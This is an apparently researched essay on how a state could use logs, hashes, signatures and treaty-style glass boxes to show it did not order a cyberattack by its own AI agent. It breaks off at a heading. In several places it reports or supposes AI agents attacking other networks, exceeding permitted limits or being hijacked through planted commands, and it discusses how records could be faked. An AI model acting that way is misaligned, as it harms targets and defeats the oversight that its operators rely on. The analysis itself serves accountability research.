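# Verifiable authorization records: how a state could show that it did not order an attack by its AI

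## Why a state might need to prove it gave no order

A verifiable authorization record is a record, which outsiders can check, of who permitted an AI system to do what, when, and within what limits. Researchers have mostly proposed such records so that companies and users can find out what their software did. A government could also want one to show a rival that it did not order an attack its AI system carried out.

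Two hypothetical states, A and B, are hostile neighbours. A's cyber command, the part of its armed forces that defends and attacks computer networks, runs an AI system. At 03:12 one night, the system disables an air-defence radar in B. A admits the system is its own but says nobody ordered the attack.

B has little reason to believe A's bare denial, because A would say the same thing if it had ordered the attack and wanted to escape the consequences. Accused states have frequently blamed harm on misunderstanding, misidentification or operational error (International Law Blog, 2026). They could now also blame a malfunctioning AI system instead of answering for their own decisions, as the philosopher Peter Asaro warned in remarks reported by the Future of Life Institute.

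Even if A is honest, B cannot see what A knows about the night's events. Kenneth Payne built this asymmetry into a 2026 simulation of nuclear crises between AI models, discussed in the forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen move with a more escalatory one, and the opponent saw the move without knowing it was an accident. B's own investigators may not learn much more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that human operators may leave fewer clues if AI carries out more of an attack.

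B needs to know whether A ordered the attack because it has to decide what to do next. Air raids often begin with attacks on radar, as the 1991 air war against Iraq did. If A gave the order, more attacks may follow, and B has grounds to scramble its aircraft or hit back. If nobody gave it, the danger is that the machine may still be running, and B's most useful demand is that A switch it off and open its files. The distinction also matters under the law of self-defence, which allows only necessary force, because force is harder to justify against a fault that A has already stopped.

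Deterrence also depends on whether A ordered the attack. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), three researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, point out in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that deterrence requires an adversary who can perceive a threat and weigh its consequences, and they doubt that an AI outside human control would do so. Retaliating against A for an attack it did not order might still teach it to be more careful. But B, the state attacked, also has a reason to be hard to persuade. If it accepted A's denial too easily, A and other states would learn that they could order an attack by AI and escape blame by denying the order.

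Some of B's decisions will come too early for any record to help. In 2016 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, suggested that autonomous weapons carry a "black box" to explain their actions. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, saw some merit in the idea but thought a report after the event would be of limited use once a malfunction had led to conflict. That objection is fair for the first minutes after 03:12, but weaker over the following days, when B is choosing between reprisal, sanctions and a demand for compensation.

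Proof that nobody gave an order would not clear A of responsibility either. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates three independent findings: whose system acted, who deployed it, and whether the commander who authorized it knew or should have known what it would do and failed to take reasonable measures. The second finding rests on a documented record of who configured and activated the system, and the framework treats deployment itself as an act that triggers the state's responsibility. The records A discloses to show that nobody ordered the attack may therefore also name the officer who switched the system on. The International Court of Justice judges whether an operation was an "armed attack" by its scale and effects, regardless of intent, so the damage to the radar would count the same with or without an order. A's denial does bear on blame and on what B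 should expect next.

A's story would have sounded speculative a few years ago. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) raised the possibility that autonomous cyber tools might "stumble into" a rival's strategic military networks during a crisis. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, added that an autonomous system can follow its programming without malfunctioning and still do something its commander would not have wanted. A more capable system might interpret its instructions too broadly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a hypothetical cyber defence system that launches pre-emptive attacks on any system it deems potentially hostile.

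Then, in 2026, leading technology companies disclosed that their models had hacked into other organizations (PBS News, *Hacks by autonomous AI agents raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, 2026). In one case, an OpenAI model attacked the machine-learning company Hugging Face. These incidents make a denial by A easier to believe, whether or not it is honest.

### Agents, instructions and permissions

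The system in the example is an AI agent, a program that pursues a task through a series of actions and chooses each step itself. It is usually built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software turns some of that text into actions and feeds the results back to the model. Suppose an officer types "find whoever is scanning our logistics network and stop them". The model outputs a request for a list of current connections, and the software fetches the list. The model then picks out a suspicious address and outputs a request for a firewall rule to block it. This loop continues until the task is finished or somebody halts it.

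Such an agent receives instructions from several sources. Its operators write standing instructions that apply to every task, and an officer sets the day's task. The agent also reads other text as it works, and some of that text may contain commands that a stranger planted. The model's earlier training affects how it responds to all of these instructions.

Permissions are a separate matter. They are the accounts, passwords, tools and network connections that let the agent act, together with the written rules on their use. *SecODD* (2026), a framework for cyber-defence agents that borrows from the rules for self-driving cars, writes permissions as lists of authorized and forbidden values. In its worked example, the agent may operate during supervised normal operation but not during maintenance or migration, and its power to isolate machines automatically lapses when information about such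 changes is missing or stale. The framework also gives separate roles to the organization that authorizes the agent and the supervisor who watches it. An agent can hold a permission that nobody has told it to use. It can also break a written limit if its owner left the network connection open.

The United States Army is developing something close to A's system. Army Cyber Command's ECHOTRIBBLE programme is mainly for offensive missions, according to documents obtained for *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), and "neutralizing" a target could mean disabling it temporarily or completely. Public records cited in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) say the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", including in air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. In one example from the slides, the software lands on a laptop,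 finds other devices nearby and makes copies of itself for them. The programme's organizers picked one company's bid on 8 October 2026 and planned a prototype for about 23 November.

Present practice is more cautious. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the head of the command, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that all work with agents still had a human in the loop. A governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* reports that Eubank had earlier described daily meetings to set the agents' guardrails and said that humans were still accountable for every risk. An authorization record would have to capture decisions like these, along with anything an officer types on the night of an attack.

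### Logs, hashes and signatures

A log is a list of events in the order in which they happened, usually with times. For the night of the attack, A's might contain four entries:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 02:40 | Officer 7 starts the agent. Task: find and stop intruders on the logistics network |
| 02:41 | Officer 7 grants permission to scan and block inside A's own networks |
| 03:09 | Agent traces an intruder to an outside address |
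| 03:12 | Agent sends a shutdown command to that address |

A would point to the second line, which puts the radar out of bounds. B would ask who kept the log, and whether an entry for 03:10 had been removed.

Hashes help with the second of B's questions. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from data and that changes if any part of the data changes. With SHA-256, a standard method, the word "hello" gives a 64-character code that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" with a capital H gives one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same code. If A deletes a line from its log, the log's hash will no longer match the old one, so anyone who kept the old hash can detect the change. Someone other than A must keep it, because A could replace its own copy with a newly calculated hash.

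A digital signature shows who vouched for a piece of data. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check signatures but not to make them. RSA, one of the oldest schemes, works even with tiny numbers. Suppose the officer's secret key is 7, the public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the hash of an order is 5. To sign the order, the officer's computer raises 5 to the 7th power, which gives 78,125, then divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14, as the signature. To check the signature, B raises 14 to the 3rd power, which gives 2,744, then divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, the hash of the order. If someone had changed the order so that its hash became 6, the remainder would not match the hash. B could work out the secret key from numbers this small, so real keys are hundreds of digits long.

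*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of security methods, describes agents that sign every action with a private key and store the results in a log built from hashes, so that no one can later disown or change an entry. That claim may be close to true for a company with one dishonest employee, but it is too strong for a state. A state issues the keys to its own officers and machines, so a government willing to lie about an attack could sign a false log as easily as a true one.

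### The argument from record to innocence

If A opens its records to B, it is relying on an argument with five premises:

1. Nobody has altered the record.
2. The record covers every channel through which an order could reach the system.
3. Nothing in the record authorizes the attack.
4. A did not build or train the system to attack without an order.
5. B can check all this without taking A's word for it.

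Therefore A did not order the attack.

If any of the first four premises is false, A may be guilty even though the other three hold. An officer could type the order at 03:05 and delete the entry at 03:20, or could pass the order by a route that the log does not cover, such as a memory stick. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the problem with an invented office case, in which an agent's log has three validly signed entries for external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway's own log shows four such emails.

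The third premise depends on what counts as authorization. In the same invented case, the user's interface logged a click of approval, but according to the paper, a click is an authorization only if it is tied to a grant from the server that issues permissions. A's files could present the opposite problem, an order that might authorize the attack without naming the target. "Stop the intruders" does not mention a radar, but some officers might take it to include one. The fourth premise concerns an order that A might have given long before the night in question. If A had trained the agent months earlier to blind B's radar whenever tension rose, the log for 03:12 could be complete and accurate yet contain no order.

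The fifth premise has a different role from the first four. Those could all be true, and A innocent, even if B had only A's word for it. B would then be right to remain doubtful. A state's problem differs most from a company's here, because a company's auditors can usually demand access, while B can only ask for it.

The argument can also establish only that A gave no order. A third state could have hijacked A's agent and aimed it at the radar, in which case B would have a different culprit to look for.

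There is no public sign that any state keeps such a record to show to a rival. The best-known published designs serve related purposes, such as showing treaty inspectors that a human controlled a given attack. As late as February 2026, *Right to History* stated that no system could produce cryptographic proof of what an agent did, who authorized it and whether it stayed within its limits. The paper offers its own design, for individuals who run agents on their own computers. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* likewise describes verification tools that several governments could all trust as still to be built, starting with an agreement on which logs, code and other material to share.

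The closest military example is an American plan to keep such records for internal use. In 2026 the US Army asked companies for defensive cybersecurity agents that keep a "complete and automated audit trail" of every action, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*. It also wanted a switch to stop pending actions within seconds and a function to undo commands already sent. These controls are for Pentagon and Army administrators, and the published requirements do not mention showing the audit trail to another country.

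## What counts as an order to an AI system

Premise 3, that nothing in the record authorizes the attack, depends partly on how the words in the record are interpreted, and A and B have opposite interests in how to read them. For example, hashes and signatures cannot settle whether an order to "stop the intruders" authorizes an attack on a foreign radar.

### From direct orders to tacit encouragement

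An order is an instruction to do a particular thing, such as "shut down the radar at this address at 03:12", given by someone with the power to command it. A standing order, such as "block any address that scans the logistics network", applies every time its condition arises until someone withdraws it. Delegated authority is decision-making power that one person gives another within limits, as when the head of A's cyber command lets Officer 7 choose which intruders to pursue. An open goal sets the result and leaves the means to whoever carries it out. In tacit encouragement, a superior gives no instruction but lets subordinates see, often by overlooking earlier offences, that a certain act would be welcome.

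Real orders mix these. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) quotes the July 1945 directive for the atomic bombing of Japan, which told an air force unit to drop its first bomb on one of four named cities once the weather allowed after about 3 August. The commander, General Carl Spaatz, had some choice over the day and the city. The unit was to drop more bombs on the listed cities as the bombs became ready, so the attack on Nagasaki needed no new order. The directive cited the approval of the secretary of war and the army chief of staff, and Knight-Boyle finds that President Truman did not initiate it. The United States still ordered the bombings.

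AI agents mostly work from open-ended goals. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of ways to control what agents may do, notes that permission for one route to a goal need not cover another. It also distinguishes a grant, which gives the agent part of a user's authority under stated conditions, from an approval, which is an explicit yes to a sensitive step. A's log might contain a grant for the whole night but no approval for anything the agent did at 03:12.

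### Six versions of the night

Even if A's record is complete and unaltered and B can read all of it, A's claim that it did not order the attack could still be true, false or a matter of interpretation, depending on what happened.

In the simplest case, an authorized officer types in the radar's address and tells the agent to disable it. The record contains the order, and A's denial is false. The denial would also be false if the officer had listed four radars and let the agent choose one.

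If the officer types "defend the network by any means", the record contains those words but doesn't mention a radar. A can truthfully say that nobody told the agent to attack the radar. But "any means" includes attacks on other people's computers, and B could fairly call that authorization. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, warn that plain language is too imprecise to be the only limit on an agent, since even a phrase like "sensitive data" means different things in different contexts. A might present evidence of how its officers had used the phrase before. If it had been in the log for a year, and every reviewer had taken it to mean A's own machines, the denial would be more plausible, though still open to argument.

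A has a much better case if the officer set a legitimate goal and confined the agent to A's own networks, as in the four-line log from the night of the attack. The record would show the goal, the limit and the agent crossing it, and "A did not order the attack" would be true. This depends on the limit, because without it B could read "find and stop intruders" almost as broadly as "by any means".

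Limits can also fail in combination. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and to send outside email, and so can leak the documents without breaking either rule. A's agent might have one permission to trace intruders to outside addresses and another to send shutdown commands, which the officer had meant only for A's own machines. The record would show that the two permissions together allowed the attack, and perhaps that nobody had considered them together. A could honestly deny ordering the attack, but B could reasonably accuse it of carelessness.

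Outsiders can rarely trace how an attack was authorized. The NotPetya malware of 2017 caused an estimated $10 billion in damage in 65 countries, and the US later indicted six Russian military intelligence officers. According to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, the chain of authorization for its spread beyond Ukraine is still undocumented.

A fourth possibility is that A's written rules forbid attacks on foreign systems but its engineers reward such attacks in training. The record would then contain no order to attack, and premise 3 would hold. If the engineers had rewarded speed, and the agent had learned to strike back because that was quickest, nobody would have ordered the attack. If they had trained it to blind B's radar, premise 4 would fail and A's denial would be false in substance.

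Commanders can undermine a written ban without changing the AI's training. Suppose the log shows that the agent entered B's networks on three earlier nights and that the reviewing officer renewed its permissions each time without comment. B would have good reason to discount the ban. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites an Australian judge who said, in a case about company directors, that boards should govern AI use by formal policy and not "just wink at" informal use. Unlike a renewal, a wink or an oral order may leave no entry in the log.

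An officer with a valid key might also give an order that exceeds the officer's powers. The record would then contain a genuinely signed instruction to attack the radar. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in payments, where an agent can produce a valid signature while acting outside its delegated purpose. They are executives of ChainIT, which has a related product to sell, but the point does not depend on the product. B would need to see the document that set the officer's powers, with proof that it existed before the attack. If the document barred such orders, A's leaders could truthfully say that they had not ordered the attack, although a member of A's armed forces had. B might still suspect that the leaders had asked the officer to give the order and take the blame.

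The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility treat the conduct of a state organ, such as a military cyber command, as the state's own if the organ acts in its official capacity, even when it exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. The record is therefore more relevant to state A's intent than to its liability.

Finally, an outsider might forge the order, for example by planting a command in a file that the agent reads. A's denial would then be true, and a perfect record would show where the text came from and that no one in A had signed it. Muruaga's design treats all such text as data and accepts authorization only from signed permissions that the model cannot change. But if a thief stole Officer 7's key and signed an order with it, the record would show an order that looked exactly like a genuine one. A's own authorization record would implicate it even though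 it was innocent, and it would need other evidence, such as a door log that placed Officer 7 elsewhere.

### What an authorization entry must contain

Some of these disputes would be shorter if A had written its permissions more carefully. A fuller version of the second line of its log might look like this:

| Field | Example | What B could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Officer 7, under powers that the head of cyber command signed on 1 March | Whether the officer could grant this permission |
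| System and version | Agent 3, version 5.1, with a hash of its software | Whether A had approved the program that attacked |
| Action, target and limits | Scan and block on A's listed addresses; send no commands elsewhere | Whether the radar was out of bounds |
| Period of validity | 4 March, 02:41 to 06:00 | Whether the permission was in force at 03:12 |
| Revocation | Duty commander may revoke; none sent by 03:12 | Whether somebody had already withdrawn it |

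In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose that military systems log the model, its version, the prompts and any human interventions. The version matters because a commercial supplier can update a model after an officer has approved it, and the new version may respond differently to the same order.

Designers of civilian agents have worked out most of the other fields. South and colleagues propose a delegation token, a digital permit that a person signs to let a specific agent act on their behalf. The token refers to the identity records of the person and the agent, and can include limits on the task. It should give an expiry time or a place to check whether it has been revoked. An outside service can check all this before giving the agent access.

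Writing the limits is harder than signing them. South and colleagues recommend starting with resources, such as files and web addresses, because ordinary software can list them and enforce limits on them. In their example, a user writes that an agent may read and change the "projectAlpha" directories but must stay out of the financial folders. A language model translates this into formal rules, which the user corrects and approves. Similarly, if A's officer wrote "stop the intruders", the software could propose a list of addresses, and the officer could check whether B's radar was on it before signing.

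Permitting an address does not specify what the agent may do there. Blackburn and colleagues tie each approval to one payment by calculating a hash from the payer, payee, amount and other details. If the agent changes the payee, the approval no longer matches. Similarly, A could calculate a hash from the command, the target address and the time window. B would then check for an approval that matched the 03:12 command, which would leave B much less to dispute.

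This precision takes time, because a person must approve each such command. The approvals may also be poor evidence if the requests come too often. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users grant permissions without properly reading them. If Officer 7 had clicked through hundreds of requests that night, a matching approval would prove that the officer clicked, but it would be weaker evidence of what A wanted.

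Software can do some of the checking instead. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a signed token with 13 fields, including the agent, the action, the resource, the declared intent and the expiry time. Before each action, a gateway compares the request with the token and checks whether the token has been revoked. An agent may pass its permission to another agent only for the same action and resource, and the new permission cannot expire later or allow more calls. Each transfer also reduces the number of further transfers allowed, so the chain of transfers must end. Such rules could link every copy of a self-copying program like ECHOTRIBBLE to the officer who released the original.

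Muruaga tested how well software can hold an agent to its declared task by inserting harmful commands into the agent's work, as if an attacker had taken over the model. Checks against the declared task cut destructive outcomes from 38.6% to 4.0% and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. The full set of controls also reduced agents' usefulness by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in two settings. The harmful commands that still get through weaken A's evidence as well as its security, because A's record would list them as permitted. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), nobody has a settled way to bind a plain-language task, a chain of an agent's decisions and the final action into one enforceable permission.

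### When permission and attack are far apart

Officer 7 granted the permission 31 minutes before the attack. The interval could be months for software that waits inside an isolated network. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* observes that such a gap lets a commander deny knowing what the system went on to do. Zhou and Zhang add that a delayed operation can remain pending after its approval has ended, as when a message is still in a queue after somebody withdraws permission to send it.

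Blycha and colleagues describe a signed mission plan that pairs each machine-checkable rule with a paragraph of an ordinary military order. The plan records which officer approved it. In their fictional exercise, a rescue drone loses radio contact while flying through mountains, and an onboard chip blocks any manoeuvre outside the rules. A revocation can reach the drone only when contact returns, but the permission also lapses automatically at limits set in the plan.

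Revocation complicates A's denial too. Suppose A authorized an attack on the radar during a crisis and revoked the permission at 03:00, but the agent attacked before the message reached it at 03:20. A had ordered the attack but no longer wanted it by the time it happened. To show this, the record would need to include when A sent the revocation and when the agent received it. B could still blame A for releasing a weapon that A could not promptly recall.

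### How nuclear forces authenticate orders

Nuclear forces have the oldest working system for checking that an order to attack is genuine. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear strike. Knight-Boyle describes how the president chooses from a book of prepared options, or asks for a new one, and proves his identity to the military command centre with a code on a plastic card known as the "biscuit". The centre converts the order into an encrypted message, reportedly about 150 characters long, containing the chosen strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and codes to unlock the weapons. Launch crews take sealed cards from locked safes and compare their codes with those in the message. In a land-based missile crew, both officers must agree that the order is valid.

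Many nuclear weapons also have a permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming them without the right code. President Kennedy endorsed these locks for weapons in NATO in June 1962. Dumbacher explains in *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* that past reforms sought to prevent rogue commanders or mistakes from causing an unauthorized launch. A says something close to this happened with its agent.

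The launch message can be short because it cites the number of a plan whose targets planners have already chosen and lawyers have reviewed. A's agent chooses its own steps, so A has no comparable set of plans to cite.

Even a perfect match between codes shows only that somebody used the right ones, and people can lose them. Bill Clinton reportedly mislaid his for months, and the FBI recovered Ronald Reagan's from a hospital bin after the 1981 assassination attempt. A match also does not show that the order was lawful. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, quotes a former head of US Strategic Command as saying that troops must follow orders "provided they are legal and have come from competent authority", and a code is evidence only of the authority. American crews use the codes to check an order before a launch, whereas B would have to judge after an attack whether to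 trust codes that A itself had issued.

The lock would help A more than the message format would. If A's agent could not send a command to any foreign network until two officers entered a code, an attack without a code would mean that the lock had failed or that somebody had bypassed it. B's experts would have a specific fault to look for. But A would lose some of the speed it wanted from an autonomous agent.

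## Published designs for recording attacks and network activity

Two published designs come close to what A needs. One would record attacks by armed drones, so that a state could prove a human ordered each of them. The other would record the traffic of military computer networks, so that a state could show it had no part in a cyberattack. A's situation falls between the two, because its own system attacked B but A says nobody gave the order.

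### Glass boxes and use-of-force identifiers

The design for drones is part of a proposed treaty against weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Such a ban is hard to police because the same drone could attack under remote control or on its own, depending perhaps only on a software setting. An army is unlikely to let foreign inspectors read that software, and it could load a new version as soon as they left. Gubrud and Altmann suggested checking attacks afterwards instead in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), which they wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that campaigns for a ban.

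Under their scheme, the state keeps a full record of every attack. The record contains the video and other data that the operator saw, a second video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands that the console received, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. These codes might be stored in physical keys that the two people must guard, and without which the weapon will not work.

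The full record would be useful to an enemy, so it stays with the state. A separate device at the console calculates a hash of the record and stores it with the time of the command to fire. The hash and the time together form a use-of-force identifier. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because anyone can examine its hardware and software. Inspectors from a treaty body visit periodically to download the identifiers and check that the boxes work. Anyone who broke into the treaty body's database would find only "strings of gibberish".

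Another glass box sits on the weapon. It detects each shot or launch and stores the time and a hash of the weapon's data. Immediately after the attack, the console sends its identifier to the weapon, and the weapon's glass box stores that too.

Suppose a drone fires two missiles in one afternoon, and the treaty body later downloads these entries:

| | Glass box at the console | Glass box on the drone |
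|---|---|---|
| First missile | Command at 14:06:21.4, hash 9b3e | Launch at 14:06:22.1; identifier 9b3e received |
| Second missile | No entry | Launch at 14:31:05.0; no identifier received |

The command for the first missile came 0.7 seconds before the launch, so the command could have caused the launch. The identifier on the drone shows that the drone was in contact with that console. To learn more, the treaty body can ask the state for the full record and check that its hash is still 9b3e. The comparison needs accurate clocks, because if the drone's clock ran a second slow, the first launch would seem to have come before the command.

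The records show no command before the second missile was launched. An operator who noticed the launch and pressed the button at 14:31:09 could not supply the missing command, because the new entry would be four seconds too late. The state would have to explain what happened. The drone's two entries are not enough to determine whether its computer chose the target, somebody fired from a console without a glass box, or the console's glass box was broken.

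*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann 2024) adds detail on how the checks might work. The treaty body could collect the hashes remotely through a secure channel as well as on visits. It would ask for the original records only once they no longer mattered to the fighting, which might take months but probably not much more than a year. It could choose attacks to check at random or because of a suspicious sign, such as a reaction too fast for a human or a swarm that split into more groups than the available operators could control. A drone that destroys itself in the attack would send its data to the control station beforehand, and the station would calculate both hashes.

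A matching set of entries is good evidence that somebody at the console ordered the attack, but it is harder to tell how much human judgment went into the order. Gubrud and Altmann complained that the Pentagon's 2012 rules allowed an operator to "select" a target but didn't explain what selecting involved. When a screen shows only one group of possible targets, the operator might just say "go". They suggested requiring an unmistakable physical action to start an attack, and a separate one to choose the target whenever there was any ambiguity.

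A determined state might also stage the evidence. A computer could send the command through the console while the system recorded an old video of an operator's hands, and the hash would match the fake record. Gubrud and Altmann say that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and claim only that their evidence would be hard to forge. In 2024, Altmann still listed cheating and ways to counter it among the subjects that needed systematic study.

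### Reading the glass boxes the other way

Under Gubrud and Altmann's treaty, the missing entry for the second missile would count against the state. A would instead want B to treat it as a sign that no human gave the order. The design is much weaker when B interprets a missing entry this way.

Showing that nobody ordered an attack is harder than showing that someone did, because the state has to rule out every command that could have led to the attack instead of producing just one. The glass box seals only data from around the moment of firing, so it would miss a standing order from the month before, or an instruction from a console that A had never registered.

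The treaty also gives a state good reason to keep its glass box working, because a state with a broken box cannot prove that its attacks were lawful. If a missing entry excused the state instead, a government planning a deniable attack would want the box to fail during the attack.

The treaty would also ban attacks that no human ordered, apart from those by a few defensive systems such as missile interceptors, so A could clear itself of ordering the attack only by admitting that it had broken the treaty. Without the treaty, A could make the same claim without admitting to a violation, but B would have no inspectors to tell it whether the boxes had been working.

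Some of the design is still useful to A. The glass box on the weapon records every launch, whether or not anyone ordered it, and the treaty body's hashes would expose any later changes to the records. If inspectors had recently confirmed that a drone could fire only on a command from a registered console, a launch with no command would point to a fault. But A would have to volunteer its records early, because B will choose its response within days and Altmann's treaty body might wait months.

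### A log to show non-involvement

Sensors can detect a missile launch. In a cyberattack, the nearest equivalent is the moment when a command leaves the attacker's network through a gateway, a computer that connects one network to others. Gateways commonly log connections already, for security. *Preventing the escalation of cyber conflicts* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2023) proposes that states use such logs to defend themselves against false accusations.

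Reinhold and Reuter, who work on technology and peace at the Technical University of Darmstadt, ask how a state that was not responsible for a cyberattack could show it, whereas most research on cyberattacks tries to identify who was responsible. Reinhold first presented the idea in *Rethinking the Attribution Problem* (2018), whose subtitle includes the phrase "plausible proof of non-involvement". The 2023 title is more cautious, using "plausibly assure" instead of "proof".

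One example is an attack in August 2017 on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The attackers apparently meant to cause explosions but made a programming mistake. Investigators blamed Iran, largely because of earlier incidents and the hostility between the two countries, although other states also had the necessary skills. Saudi Arabia reportedly feared another attempt, and the two governments had few official channels left for discussing it. In 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian research institute that it linked to the malware. A government in Iran's position might have benefited in 2017 from evidence that it had not ordered the attack.

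Reinhold and Reuter propose that states log the connections at every gateway between their military or intelligence networks and the outside world. Each entry would record when the connection opened and closed, its source or destination, how much data passed and, if possible, the type of application, but not the content. The state would sign the entries as it stored them, so that later changes would be detectable. The log would also include the logging rules, so that an outsider could see whether anyone had configured the gateway to ignore certain addresses.

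The logs would have to be relevant, sufficient and timely. They are relevant if they cover all connections with the victim's networks, with the particular machines under attack, and with any third-party computers that the attacker may have used as relays. They are sufficient if they cover enough of the accused state's networks, in enough detail, for someone else to check the claim. They are timely if the state supplies them promptly and for the whole period of the attack.

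That period may be long. Reinhold and Reuter cite reports by the security company Mandiant, which found that victims took an average of 146 days worldwide to notice an intrusion in 2016, and up to 469 days in Europe and the Middle East. The worldwide average had fallen to 56 days by 2019. If an intruder entered B's network in the spring and attacked in the autumn, a state that deleted its logs after a month would have no records from the time of entry.

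In their model of a dispute, B suffers an attack by C, a hostile state that has taken over a computer in D, an uninvolved country. B suspects A. The log would then help as follows:

1. B finds the intrusion, traces it to D's network and works out when it took place.
2. B asks D for the logs of that network. D may refuse, or may have none.
3. B asks A for the logs of all its military and intelligence gateways over the same period.
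4. A shortens the addresses in its logs, so that they identify networks but not single machines, and hands the logs over.
5. B, or a neutral body such as a United Nations institution, looks for connections from A to B's damaged systems. It also looks for connections from A to D that match the attack in time and volume.

Suppose C's commands reached the computer in D at 22:14, 22:31 and 22:52. If A's logs show no traffic to D's network all evening, B has less reason to blame A, though B still doesn't know about C. If the logs show connections at those three times, A needs to explain them. Reinhold and Reuter expect searching the logs to be quick, because log files are plain text and rarely exceed a few gigabytes.

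Reinhold and Reuter acknowledge that state A could evade the scheme by using a proxy, such as a group of supposedly independent "patriotic hackers" on civilian computers. The scheme deliberately excludes civilian networks because logging them would amount to mass surveillance. A could also leave a gateway out of the scheme or program one to skip certain connections. Special hardware that protects the logging software would make this harder, but they accept that nothing can fully prevent it while the state controls its own logs.

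B can make one check itself, by comparing its own logs with A's version. If B's logs show a connection from A that is missing from A's version, B has caught A cheating. This works only for a direct attack. When the attack comes through D, B's logs show D's address, and B would need D's records to make the same comparison.

An honest state also has reason to fear sharing its logs, because logs that clear A of attacking B might reveal that A was spying on someone else at the time. Shortening the addresses hides some of this, but not the fact that A's intelligence service was connected to a third country's ministry network all night.

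Reinhold and Reuter's main answer to cheating is that it destroys a state's credibility and makes all its later denials worthless. This argument is persuasive for a state that expects many accusations over many years, but less so for a government considering a single attack that it thinks is worth the lost credibility.

### When the attack came from the state's own AI

The log would do little to help A show that it did not order the attack. It would record a connection from A's gateway to B's radar at 03:12, which B alleges and A has already admitted. But an officer's instruction to the agent might travel only between computers inside A's network. In that case it would not cross the gateway, and the log would be the same whether Officer 7 had typed "disable the radar" or "stop the intruders".

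The log could still help A in other ways. For example, it might show that an unknown address connected to the agent at 03:05, which would support a claim that an outsider had hijacked the agent. Reinhold and Reuter suggest a similar extension for states whose computers hackers have used without their knowledge. But A's own officers can also connect from outside, so B would want to know who made the connection.

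The log could also show what else A's forces were doing. If the attack on the radar was the start of an air raid, B might expect the log to show weeks of connections to B's other radars and command posts. Reinhold and Reuter also note that a state could calm a crisis this way, by showing that it has not taken the steps that usually precede an attack. This would help B judge whether more attacks are coming, which is its most urgent question, even if it doesn't establish who ordered the first one.

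Finally, the log could show how quickly the attack developed. Reinhold and Reuter are hopeful that logs will catch state operations because these typically take years to plan and depend on long-lived connections to the target. A's agent traced an intruder at 03:09 and attacked three minutes later. If A's gateways had no earlier contact with the radar, the lack of contact would support A's story over a planned operation. But this inference is weakening as AI improves, because a capable agent might carry out an ordered attack just as quickly.

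### A synthesis: recording orders to an AI agent

Neither design records the orders that reach an AI agent, but a state could combine parts of both, as sketched below. Neither pair of researchers has proposed this combination.

| Part of the record | Where the idea comes from | What it would contain for the night of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A sealed copy of every input to the agent | The glass box at the console, extended from commands to fire to all instructions, permissions and other text | Officer 7's task at 02:40 and permission at 02:41, and every file the agent read |
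| A physical key for each officer | Gubrud and Altmann | Officer 7's code on both entries |
| A log of every connection the agent makes | The glass box on the weapon, and Reinhold and Reuter's gateways | The command to B's radar at 03:12 |
| The logging rules | Reinhold and Reuter | A hash showing that the rules had not changed since March |
| Hashes in the hands of an outsider | Gubrud and Altmann's treaty body | Hashes of all the above, sent out every few minutes |
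| Originals on request | Both, but at Reinhold and Reuter's speed | The inputs themselves, within days |

B would start with the command that its own logs show reaching the radar at 03:12. It would find the same command in A's connection log, then read backwards through every input the agent had received since it started. The outsider's hashes would show whether A had rewritten any of these records since the attack. If no input authorized an attack on the radar, that would support the third premise of A's argument, that the record contains no order.

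In Reinhold and Reuter's scheme, the accused state stores and signs its own logs, a weakness that the outsider addresses. Their scheme in turn addresses a weakness in the glass-box design, which starts a full record only when somebody fires. A record for an AI agent has to run all the time, because the relevant instruction may come hours before anyone knows that there will be an attack. It should also include an entry for each interval in which no instruction arrived. Otherwise B could not tell an hour without instructions from an hour when the recorder was off.

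Combining the two designs has drawbacks that neither has alone. Altmann argues that glass boxes would add a negligible amount to the price of a drone, and that hashes would reveal nothing useful. But to check that a recorder captured every input to a cyber command's agents, inspectors would need to know how many agents there were and how officers reached them, which few cyber commands would want to reveal.

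It would also fail for software like the US Army's planned ECHOTRIBBLE tool, which would copy itself inside isolated networks. Once such a program was inside B's network, its commands would not pass through A's gateways. A could record the instructions it gave the program before release, and perhaps collect a report if the program ever made contact again. The only log of the attack itself might be on B's machines.

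### The Autonomy Under Law architecture

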